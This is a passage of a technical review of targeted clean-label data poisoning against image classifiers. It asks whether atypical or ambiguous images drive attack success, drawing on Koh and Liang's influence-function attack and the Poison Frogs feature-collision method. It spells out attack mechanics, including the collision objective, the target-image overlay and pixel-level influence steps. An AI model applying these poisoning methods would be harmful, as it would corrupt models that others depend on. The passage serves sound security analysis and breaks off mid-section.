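# Data poisoning attacks that rely on atypical images, and whether they are a real threat

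## What are these attacks, and what makes an image atypical?

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into classes from labelled examples. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model later makes errors the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. The threat has become more pressing because developers now build training sets by harvesting material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, so an outsider can put a doctored picture online and wait for a bot to collect it.

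In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They then changed the pixels of a single training photograph too slightly for a person to see and retrained the classifier. For more than half of the test photographs they tried, one such change was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The target image is the test photograph that the attacker wants misclassified, and the attacker never alters it. The poison image is the altered training photograph, and the base image is the clean photograph it was made from.

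Poisoning leaves the target image alone, unlike the better-known adversarial example, in which the attacker edits the image that the model is about to classify. Some settings rule out such editing. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) mentions a face-recognition camera at a staffed security desk, where anyone wearing a strange pair of glasses would draw attention.

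### Kinds of poisoning attack

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker changes and in which inputs the model then gets wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), illustrates the main kinds with a road-sign classifier. An indiscriminate attack shifts the boundary between the classes so that the model mistakes stop signs in general for speed limit signs. A targeted attack barely moves the boundary except around one particular stop sign, which the model then misreads. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to associate a pattern, such as a small patch, with the class "speed limit", and then misreads any stop sign that carries the pattern.

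| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Training data only | Test inputs in general |
| Targeted | Training data only | One chosen input, or a few |
| Backdoor | Training data, and later the test input, by adding the trigger | Any input that carries the trigger |

Developers usually notice an indiscriminate attack because it lowers the accuracy they measure. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to notice this way because they barely change ordinary accuracy.

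"Clean-label" describes a restriction on the attacker that can apply to any row of the table. In a clean-label attack, the poison images carry the label a human would give them, so a doctored dog still looks like a dog and is labeled "dog". Most research on targeted attacks assumes this restriction because an attacker who controls the labels can add the target fish itself to the training set labeled "dog", and the model will probably memorize the wrong answer. The restriction also fits how people collect data. If someone scrapes a poison image from a web page and a human annotator labels it, a clean-label attack can work even though the attacker doesn't control the label.

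### The targeted attack as a two-level problem

A targeted attack contains one optimisation inside another. The victim picks the model that best fits the training data, and the attacker picks training data with the victim's choice in mind. This is how it looks in the notation of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*:

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_p}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p),\, w_*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell(\mathcal{D}_{tr},\, w)$$

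The right-hand part describes the victim's training. The victim receives a training set $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ that contains clean images and the attacker's poison images $\mathcal{D}_p$. Training adjusts the model's weights $w$ to minimize the loss $\ell$, which is large when the model gives low probability to the labels it is given. The resulting weights are $w_*$.

The left-hand part describes the attacker. $x_t$ is the target image, say a photograph of a fish, and $y_p$ is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to it, say "dog". $\ell((x_t, y_p), w_*)$ is then the trained model's loss on the fish if "dog" were the correct answer. The lower this loss is, the more confidently the model classifies the fish as a dog. The attacker can lower it only through $\mathcal{D}_p$.

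Two limits apply to $\mathcal{D}_p$. The first is the poisoning budget, $\varepsilon = |\mathcal{D}_p| / |\mathcal{D}_{tr}|$, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Xu and colleagues mostly use 1%, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. One altered photograph in a training set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs is a budget of about 0.06%. The second limit is the clean-label condition, which researchers usually impose by capping how much each pixel may differ from the base image.

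The attack succeeds only if the model assigns the target the class $y_p$. With two classes, any misclassification of the target is a success. With ten, the criterion is stricter, so an attack meant to get an airplane classified as a frog fails if the model classifies it as a ship.

The formula has no term for keeping all other predictions unchanged, although that is part of the goal. The survey by Cinà and colleagues gives a version in which the attacker also minimises the loss on ordinary clean images. The same template covers the other attacks. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker maximises the loss on clean images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker minimises the loss on images that carry the trigger, measured against the wrong class.

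Solving the problem directly takes a lot of compute. The poison images affect the target only through $w_*$, so in principle the attacker must train a whole model to evaluate each candidate set of poisons. Practical attacks use shortcuts, and how well a shortcut works depends on how the victim trains and what the attacker knows about that training.

In transfer learning, the victim takes a network that somebody else has trained and retrains part of it, often only the last layer. Koh and Liang built the dog and fish classifier this way. They took Inception v3, an image network already trained on a large photo collection, and froze everything except the top layer. In that case $w$ covers only the top layer, and the frozen part turns each image into a fixed list of numbers, its features. An attacker who knows the frozen part can compute a poison image's features, and training won't change them.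 When a network is trained from scratch, every layer starts from random weights and changes during training, so the features change too, and the poison image's features may end up different from what the attacker planned. Shafahi and colleagues also ran experiments in which all layers were trainable, but they started from pretrained weights, so those experiments fall between the two cases.

A white-box attacker knows the victim's model. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clean training set, the network's design, the training procedure and the fact that the target is in the test set, because they wanted to measure the strongest possible threat. A black-box attacker does not know the model and has to craft the poisons on a substitute model, hoping that they also work on the real one. Xu and colleagues note that success then drops severely. The attacker in *Poison Frogs!* falls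 between the two, knowing the network and its weights but not the training data. This is a fair assumption when so many developers start from the same few public networks. Even a black-box attacker needs to have the target image in advance for this kind of attack. Cinà and colleagues warn that poisons tuned to one test image should not be expected to work on another, even one of the same class.

### What "atypical" means

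The two-level problem takes the target image as given and does not specify which training images the attacker should alter. In practice the attacker may get to choose both, and some choices work far better than others. Researchers often describe the better choices as outliers or as atypical, but these words cover at least three different properties, and an image can have some of them without the others.

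An image may be *ambiguous to the model*. The usual measure is confidence, the probability the model gives its top class. For a classifier that tells dogs from fish, confidence ranges from 50%, when the model rates both classes equally likely, to 100%.

An image may be *far from other images of its class*. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, a paper on when to trust a model's predictions, define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

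$$a_X(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y).$$

Here $P(X = x \mid Y = y)$ is how densely images of class $y$ cluster around $x$. The formula takes the class that fits best, and the minus sign makes the score high when even that class fits badly. Fitting a bell curve to each class in the network's second-to-last layer gives estimates of the densities. When used on poisoning, the score can miss images that are atypical of their own class. A dog that looks just like a fish gets a low score because it fits the fish class well, even though it lies far from the other dogs. Measuring distance from an image's own class requires replacing the maximum over classes with the value for the true class.

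Finally, an image may be *of a rare kind*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure how atypical a whole class is with $a_Y(y) = -\log P(Y = y)$, where $P(Y = y)$ is the class's share of the data. If dogs and fish each make up half the data, both score about 0.7, while a class that makes up one image in a thousand scores about 6.9. The same reasoning applies to small groups inside a class, such as a breed with ten photographs among 900 dogs.

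*Beyond Confidence* uses pictures of hogs to show that an image can have one of the first two properties without the other. One image is ambiguous but not far from its class. The model has low confidence because "hog" and "comic book" are both reasonable labels, even though the training data contain many similar images. The model is confident about a toy hog, though it saw nothing similar in training. It is uncertain about an origami hog, which is also unfamiliar.

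An image of a rare kind of dog is not necessarily atypical. Suppose ten of the 900 dogs are greyhounds, all photographed side-on in the same studio. Each greyhound image closely resembles the other nine, and the model may classify all ten with high confidence. A Labrador is a common kind of dog, but a photo of one taken from above through a wet window may look like no other dog image in the training set.

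These properties overlap in real data, which is why people confuse them, but one is a poor substitute for another. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared predictions made at similar confidence, the model was wrong more often on the atypical inputs, so distance gave information about errors that confidence did not. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) scores examples with five measures of how well a dataset represents them. The rankings agree in many ways, and where they disagree, the differences help identify exceptions that the model has memorised and uncommon sub-groups within a class.

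The poisoning literature does not always distinguish distance from ambiguity. Shafahi and colleagues say that outliers should be easier to flip because they lie far from other training samples in their class. But they tested this by attacking the 50 airplanes that their model classified correctly with the lowest confidence, which selects for ambiguity. These attacks succeeded more often than attacks on random airplanes, which is evidence about ambiguous targets but does little to support the claim about distance. The measure that Xu and colleagues propose, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is also closer to a measure of ambiguity. EPA is how often a test image is classified correctly, averaged over many clean training runs and all their epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

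### Carrying the attack or suffering it

An atypical image can be the training image that the attacker alters. Koh and Liang found that altering ambiguous or mislabelled training photographs is effective, and they give the example of a picture containing both a dog and a fish. The test image whose classification changes as a result can be ordinary. An atypical image can also be the target, as with the low-confidence airplanes, and then the poisons can be made from ordinary pictures of frogs.

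When the atypical image is in the training set, the threat depends on the attacker's access to the data. An attacker who can only edit pictures the victim already holds can succeed only if the collection contains a suitable one, but an attacker who can contribute pictures can easily make one, for example by photographing a dog next to an aquarium. Very ambiguous training images should be rare, so the defender could have someone check them before training.

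Such checks don't help much when the atypical image is the target, because the target is unaltered and arrives only after training. The threat then depends on whether anyone has a reason to want that image misclassified, and researchers disagree about this.

Xu and colleagues argue that security is about the worst case, and that an attack which works only on easy targets "does not reflect the real threat". They want evaluations to focus on the images that are hardest to get misclassified. There is a good case for this, because someone who wants a camera to misidentify one particular person, or a spam filter to block one particular email, can't switch to an easier target. If the attack works only on blurry or peculiar pictures, most such plans fail, and a success rate inflated by easy targets overstates the danger.

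Shafahi and colleagues, however, observe that a "smart attacker" will pick a target that is easy to manipulate. A criminal with a hundred equally useful malicious programs needs the malware detector to pass only one. The threat from that attacker lies in the easy targets, and the hard ones hardly matter. The appeal to the worst case can also support this view, because the worst case for a defender is ordinarily the attacker's best opportunity. Xu and colleagues accept something like this when they advise defenders to find the most vulnerable test images in advance and protect those. The seriousness of the threat therefore depends a good deal on how freely an attacker can choose the target, which varies between applications.

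## How can one ambiguous training image change a prediction?

An attacker who wants a model to classify a fish as a dog, and who can alter one training photograph, must choose which photograph to alter and how. To avoid retraining the model for every option, Koh and Liang used influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Influence functions also explain why an ambiguous photograph can make a good poison image.

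### From extra weight to altered pixels

Training finds the model weights $w_*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training images, so each image counts for $1/n$ of the total. Suppose one training image $z$ gets a little extra weight $\alpha$. The average loss has zero slope in every direction at $w_*$, but the extra term adds a slope of $\alpha \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*)$, where the gradient $\nabla_w \ell(z, w_*)$ lists the slopes of the image's loss with respect to each model weight. The minimum then moves to the point where the curvature of the average loss cancels the added slope.

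The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures this curvature. A small shift $\Delta$ in the weights changes the slopes by about $H\Delta$. Setting $H\Delta + \alpha \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*)$ to zero gives

$$\Delta \approx -\alpha\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*).$$

The attacker cares about the loss on the target, $z_t$, which here means the target image together with its correct label. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the target's loss gives the change in that loss per unit of extra weight:

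$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{weight}}(z, z_t) = -\nabla_w \ell(z_t, w_*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*).$$

If the value is positive, giving $z$ more weight makes the model less likely to classify the target correctly. Removing $z$ from the training set is the same as setting $\alpha = -1/n$, so the formula also predicts the effect of leaving an image out, without retraining.

The inverse Hessian determines how far a given tilt moves the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and its average loss curves strongly along the first (a second derivative of 1) and weakly along the second (0.01). The inverse Hessian multiplies a tilt along the first weight by 1 and a tilt along the second by 100. A single image can't move the weights much in directions that would raise the loss on many other training images, because curvature is high there, but it can move them a long way in directions that barely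 affect the other images.

Koh and Liang checked that the inverse Hessian matters by training a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the 7s in the training set made the model worse at recognising a test 7, but leaving the inverse Hessian out of the formula made all of them look helpful.

Altering an image is a matter of taking the weight $1/n$ away from the original and giving it to the altered version. If $\delta$ is the change to the pixels $x$, the altered image's gradient differs from the original's by about $[\nabla_x \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*)]\,\delta$. Putting this difference where the gradient of $z$ stood gives the second formula:

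$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pixel}}(z, z_t)^\top = -\nabla_w \ell(z_t, w_*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*).$$

The vector $\mathcal{I}_{\text{pixel}}$ has one entry for each pixel, and changing the training image by $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about $\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{pixel}}^\top \delta$. To increase the loss, the attacker raises the pixels with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones.

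Both formulas assume that the average loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single minimum that training has reached. A classifier with only one trainable layer can meet these conditions, but a deep network trained from scratch normally doesn't.

### Why an uncertain image pulls harder

With only its top layer trainable, Koh and Liang's dog and fish classifier is equivalent to logistic regression on the network's features. Let $x$ now stand for an image's features and let $y$ be $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a fish. The probability that the model gives to the image's label is

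$$p = \sigma(y\, w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient works out to $-(1-p)\,y\,x$. With $p_t$ for the model's confidence in the target's correct label, the first influence formula becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{weight}}(z, z_t) = -\,y_t\, y\,(1 - p_t)(1 - p)\; x_t^\top H^{-1} x.$$

A training image's effect on the target is thus proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the image's label. The Hessian also depends on confidence, because each training image adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$.

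| Confidence in the image's label | Pull, $1-p$ | Pull relative to a 90% image | Curvature factor, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 77% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 5% (probably mislabelled) | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

An image at 77% confidence changes a prediction 2.3 times as much as one at 90% if all other factors are equal, which they seldom are. The term $x_t^\top H^{-1} x$ depends on the features of both images, and even its sign can vary among images of one class. When Koh and Liang looked for the training images that most helped their network recognise a particular clownfish, some of the most helpful were images of dogs. Low confidence makes an image a promising candidate, but its features also affect whether it suits a particular target.

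The attack changes an image's features instead of its weight, so the relevant quantity is how the gradient responds to such a change. Differentiating $-(1-p)\,y\,x$ with respect to $x$ gives

$$-\,y\,(1-p)\,I + p\,(1-p)\,x\,w^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both terms contain $1-p$. Going from 90% confidence to 77% multiplies the first by 2.3 and the second by about 2, so the argument about confidence carries over to altered images almost unchanged.

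The curvature column helps to explain why the whole classifier was easy to change. Only one of the 1,800 training images had a confidence below 90%, so all the others had a curvature factor of 0.09 or less, out of a maximum of 0.25. The classifier also had few training images for its number of features, which Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), who rebuilt the same task in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give as 2,048. With 1,800 images, the training data provides no curvature in at least 248 directions in the space of weights, so the only curvature there comes from regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang observed that their attack moved the altered image in directions where the training data varied little, and that the model then overfitted in those directions.

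### The dog and fish attack

The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. Koh and Liang attacked each of those separately, starting from clean training data every time. They computed the pixel formula for a training image and moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the target's loss, while limiting the total change. Then they retrained the top layer, recomputed the formula and took the next step, up to 100 times. Recomputing matters because the formula holds only for small changes.

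Altering one training image changed the prediction on 335 of the 591 targets (57%). Altering two changed it on 77% of targets, and altering ten changed it on all but one.

They also tried to change several predictions with one altered image. They took 30 photographs of the first author's dog, in various poses and against various backgrounds, and altered one training image to raise the average loss over all 30. The retrained model misclassified 16 of them. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence on it was 77%, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%.

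Such small edits can have this effect because the frozen network magnifies them. The edits moved the images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when both are measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when both are measured in the network's features. Koh and Liang note that their method is mathematically equivalent to a 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues on a simpler classifier of handwritten digits. The earlier attack had to change the digits visibly.

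Digital photographs usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. To keep their changes invisible, Koh and Liang allowed only those that disappear when the values are rounded to these levels, so an attacker who saved the poison image as an ordinary 8-bit file would lose the alteration. This probably isn't much of an obstacle, because changes of a level or two would survive saving and still be hard to see. But the 57% result came from feeding the altered values directly into training, not from an uploaded image file.

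### Did the attack depend on ambiguous images?

The mathematics supports Koh and Liang's remark that ambiguous or mislabelled training images are effective to alter, and the picture of the dog and the fish illustrates it, but it is only one picture. Koh and Liang did not repeat the attack on the 30 photographs using a training image that the model classified with, say, 99% confidence, so the 16 misclassified photographs don't show how much the ambiguity contributed. The 30 photographs also all showed the same dog, and a shift that changes the prediction on one photograph of an animal is likely to affect others of it.

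The results with several images show that strong ambiguity wasn't necessary. Only one training image had a confidence below 90%, so any attack that altered ten images must have used at least nine on which the model was at least 90% confident, and these attacks succeeded almost every time. Some of the nine may still have been ambiguous compared with the other training images, because the table's factor $1-p$ is ten times larger at 90% than at 99%. But if the model's confidence is any guide, a person would not have struggled to label them. A defender who found and deleted the dog-and-fish picture would have removed the best single candidate and left the attacker with 1,799 others.

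Ordinary test images were vulnerable too. With more poison images, the attack succeeded on 590 of 591 targets; success would have levelled off earlier if only blurry or peculiar targets were vulnerable. Even the single-image attack worked on more than half of the targets, too many for all of them to have been unusual. These results are the paper's strongest evidence that poisoning is not only a problem of atypical images.

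But the task suited the attacker in several ways. It had only two classes, and the victim retrained only the top layer. The attacker knew the whole training set, could choose among all 1,800 images, and could compute exact gradients through the frozen network. Shafahi and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate on the same task with a different method, so near-total success may reflect how easy the task is.

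The small training set also helps the attack. One image in 1,800 carries about 670 times the weight of one image in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs. More images also add curvature to the training loss in directions that a smaller set leaves flat. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

Some backdoor attacks also take advantage of ambiguous images by planting their trigger in training images that are hard for a model to classify. The dog and fish experiment does not show whether the reasoning about influence still holds when training updates the whole network.

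### How far influence estimates hold

Koh and Liang retrained the classifier after every step, so their success rates count real changes in predictions. An inaccurate influence estimate would have led the attacker to change the wrong pixels and weakened the attack, but it could not have produced a false success. Accuracy matters more for explaining which training images are dangerous, because if the estimates fail in deep networks, no one can use the logistic regression formula to identify those images there.

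The usual test compares the estimated effect of removing a training image with the actual effect of removing it and retraining. In Koh and Liang's own test with logistic regression on handwritten digits, the two matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network with about 2,600 weights, whose training had not reached a minimum, and found a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

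Errors can be large even when only one layer trains. On the dog and fish task, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence functions typically underestimate the effect of removing images. The ordinary formula computes the curvature with the image still in the training set, but removing the image also removes its contribution to the curvature, which leaves the weights freer to move. Their correction divides the estimate by $1-h$. Here $h$ is the image's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in its own direction:

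$$h = p\,(1-p)\; x^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}\, x,$$

where $H_{\text{sum}}$ is the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average. At a leverage of 0.5 the corrected estimate is twice the original. Leverage contains the factor $p(1-p)$ from the table, which is about twice as large at 77% confidence as at 90%. The ordinary formula therefore tends to understate the effect of ambiguous images most, when their features are otherwise comparable.

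Rubinstein and Hopkins also planted mislabelled images, such as a car labelled "truck", in a different training set. Influence functions, the standard formula, again tended to underestimate how much each planted image changed the prediction in this simple setting.

In deep networks the estimates can be too high or too low, and they often correlate only weakly with the actual effects. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when estimated and actual effects put the training images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 with weight decay, a form of regularisation, and 0.35 without it. Estimates also got worse as networks became deeper or wider.

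The choice of test image also mattered. On CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues compared the test image with the highest loss to one with median loss. For LeNet, an early and fairly shallow network, the correlation was 0.69 for the highest-loss image and 0.46 for the median-loss one. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, it was 0.36 and 0.09. Influence functions might therefore guide an attacker better on targets the model already gets badly wrong, which are the least useful to attack. Each figure comes from a single test image, so this is weak evidence at most.

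On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between the estimates and the retraining results for two test images chosen at random. They doubted the retrained models as much as the estimates. When they trained the original model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports the same problem in a small network trained on a table of concrete measurements. The correlation for single removals was close to zero, and the effect appeared only in averages over many training runs with different random seeds.

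Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, take a kinder view of the estimates. They traced the mismatch to five sources and found that three did most of the damage:

- The formula describes a model that continues training from its current weights, whereas proper retraining starts from random ones.
- Practitioners add a term to make the Hessian invertible, and this term keeps the predicted weights close to the current ones.
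- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from the additional training itself.

Errors in the linear approximation and in the numerical solution were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the model would change if it lost an image but had to keep its other predictions close to what they were. They consider this estimate good enough for finding mislabelled images and even for poisoning. That may be right if the victim only adjusts an existing model. If the victim trains from scratch, the attack's success depends on the retrained model, so an accurate estimate of a different change is not much help.

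More recent work has not made the original method accurate. According to *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025), freezing layers to speed up the calculation does not restore accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, says the original form performs poorly in practice. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested newer approximations on language models by training with and without the sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern or fact. The highest-scoring training examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

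Even so, an image the network is unsure about pushes the scores more at each training step. In any classifier trained with the usual loss, the slope with respect to the score of the labelled class is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. It is hard to predict how thousands of such steps will change the network's answer on one particular target.

A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), computes the exact influence function by differentiating backwards through the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and predicted the retrained network's loss on individual test images. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for older methods. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the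 exact calculation with ten random seeds and found correlations of 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

The computation required is an obstacle for someone who wants to study thousands of test images, since each needs its own backward pass, but a targeted attacker needs only one. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, a pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. However, their predictions apply to a model whose starting weights and order of training images are fixed, and an outside attacker would rarely know either. Their experiments also removed images, 500 at a time, rather than altering them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses gradients of this kind to create poisoned training data, but the data is meant to lower overall accuracy, so the result is not evidence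 of how much one altered photograph can affect one target.

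## Why are some test images easier to misclassify than others?

Koh and Liang's single altered photograph was enough for 57% of their targets, and later attacks also work much better on some test images than on others. Xu and colleagues tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 59% of the 900 combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

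A test image can be easy to misclassify because the model gave its top two classes nearly equal scores, or because few training images support its classification. *Poison Frogs!* relies on both ideas, and its simple attack shows how each would help an attacker.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues sidestep the two-level problem because they never simulate the victim's training. They make a poison image that looks like a dog to a person but has almost the same features as the target fish. Let $f(x)$ be the features that the network computes for an image $x$ in its second-to-last layer, $x_t$ the target image and $x_b$ the base image. The poison image is then

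$$x_p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\, \|x - x_b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is small when the poison's features match the target's, and the second is small when its pixels match the base image. The constant $\beta$ balances the two terms. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the pixels to bring the poison's features closer to the target's and averaging the result with the base image to undo some of the visible change.

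A model trained on clean data classifies the finished poison image as a fish, because its features are those of a fish. But a human annotator labels it "dog", so when the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to move until the poison image falls on the dog side. The target has almost the same features as the poison image, so it tends to end up on the dog side too. The last layer scores an image by $w^\top f(x)$, so their scores can differ by at most $\|w\|$ times the distance between their features.

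Shafahi and colleagues tried this on the dog-versus-fish task with 1,099 targets, adding one poison image and retraining the last layer each time. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Accuracy on the test set fell from 99.5% by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

The paper attributes the perfect result to the size of the last layer, which had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 training images, including the poison. With more weights than images and no duplicates, training can normally find weights that fit every label, even the dog label on a poison image whose features resemble those of a fish. The target is not in the training set, so no training label keeps it classified as a fish. Adding 900 cats as a third class did not stop the attack, because it raised the number of weights to 6,144 and the number of clean images to only 2,700. The attack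 then succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets.

The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, so its results can't be used to tell which images are easier to misclassify. But those targets were the whole test set after duplicates were removed, so the result confirms what Koh and Liang's attacks had suggested, that ordinary images are also vulnerable when only the last layer is trained. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable in transfer learning.

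### What happens when every layer trains

In the dog and fish attacks, retraining rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a small CIFAR-10 network, retraining all its layers from pretrained weights, and the boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree.

With one poison frog and a target airplane, the attack failed. The two images had nearly identical features before retraining, but afterwards the poison was back among the frogs and the target was still among the airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the poison matches the target's features by exploiting flaws in how the early layers compute them. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrects those flaws, so the network learns to tell the two images apart. They suggest that a single poison image may not be enough even for an extreme outlier.

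To make the separation harder, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

$$x_b \leftarrow 0.3\, x_t + 0.7\, x_b .$$

Another experiment used 50 poison images made from 50 different base images, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The network had to find features that distinguished the target from all 50 at once. It often failed, and retraining moved the target's features into the wrong class along with the poisons. With birds as targets and dogs as base images, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time over 30 trials. It succeeded more often with more poisons or a more visible overlay.

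Shafahi and colleagues also studied one airplane target in detail and found that the attack failed if they left out the overlay, the variety of base images or the feature optimisation. The overlay makes the clean-label condition harder to meet, because each poison then contains a faint image of the target. They admit that the frogs with airplane overlays did not always look clean, although a person who has never seen the target may not recognise it.

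When only the last layer is trained, the attack has to move the decision boundary past the target, so the target's distance from the boundary matters. When all layers are trained, the target has to share enough features with the poisons that the network doesn't separate them. A target the network is uncertain about may be easier to misclassify in this case too, but its closeness to the boundary no longer guarantees it.

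### Distance from the boundary

Shafahi and colleagues give two reasons for an attacker to choose unusual targets. Points near the decision boundary need less manipulation, and the boundary can move around an isolated point without reducing accuracy much elsewhere. The mathematics of the last-layer case supports both reasons.

For a classifier with two classes, the natural measure of distance from the boundary is the log-odds of the correct class,

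$$m_t = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the model's confidence in the target's correct label. The prediction changes when $m_t$ falls below zero. At 60% confidence $m_t$ is 0.4, at 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. The attacker has to move the 99% target about eleven times as far as the 60% one, although their confidences differ by only 39 percentage points.

How far one poison moves the target follows from the influence formula for logistic regression. Let $x_t$ now stand for the target's features. If a poison image has the same features as the target but the opposite label, adding it to $n$ training images changes the log-odds by about

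$$\Delta m_t \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,(1-p)\; x_t^\top H^{-1} x_t ,$$

where $p$ is the clean model's confidence in the poison's label. The clean model gives the poison and the target the same class probabilities, so $1-p$ equals $p_t$. A confident target therefore comes with a poison that pulls harder, 0.99 against 0.60 in the example, which reduces the 99% target's disadvantage from a factor of eleven to about seven. This is a first-order estimate and only a rough guide to a change as large as 4.6.

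The term $x_t^\top H^{-1} x_t$ is large when few training images resemble the target, because the loss then has little curvature in the target's direction. Such an isolated target can therefore be easier to misclassify than a typical one, even if the model is equally confident about both.

With more than two classes, the difficulty of misclassifying an image depends on the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of the class the attacker wants, so overall confidence can mislead the attacker. Suppose the model gives one airplane 50% for "airplane", 45% for "ship" and 0.1% for "frog". The gap to "ship" is $\log(0.5/0.45) \approx 0.1$, but the gap to "frog" is $\log(0.5/0.001) \approx 6.2$. Another airplane, with 90% for "airplane" and 5% for "frog", has a gap to "frog" of only 2.9, so it should be easier to misclassify as a frog even though the model is more confident that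 it is an airplane. When the victim trains from scratch, these gaps also vary between training runs, which is one reason EPA averages over many runs.

### The test on uncertain airplanes

Shafahi and colleagues tested their advice on the 50 low-confidence airplanes. All layers were trainable, and each attack used 50 poison frogs with a 30% overlay. The attack succeeded on 70% of these airplanes, compared with 53% of random targets.

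This gap could be chance. Shafahi and colleagues don't state how many random targets the 53% rests on, but their other success rates come from 30 trials each, and 16 successes out of 30 would give 53%. On that assumption, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50} + \frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{30}} \approx 0.11 .$$

The 17-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the two groups were equally easy to attack, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 points in favour of the random targets to 39 points in favour of the uncertain ones. An experiment would need roughly 130 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17 points.

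The test also selected the airplanes by the network's overall confidence, not by how close they were to being classified as "frog", which may have made the effect look smaller. On the other hand, an airplane that the network barely classifies correctly might change class after any retraining, so a comparison run without poisons would help. Confidence alone did not determine whether the attack worked, since it failed on 15 of the 50 most uncertain airplanes and succeeded on about half of the random ones.

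### Predictions that depend on a few training images

Research on memorisation that does not concern attacks supports the argument about isolated targets. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of image. Photos of birds, for example, show different species, and show them close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain some kinds only once. A model may be unable to classify other images of such a kind correctly unless it learns the label of that one example.

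Feldman measures how far training algorithm $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of training image $x_i$ by comparing models $h$ trained with and without it:

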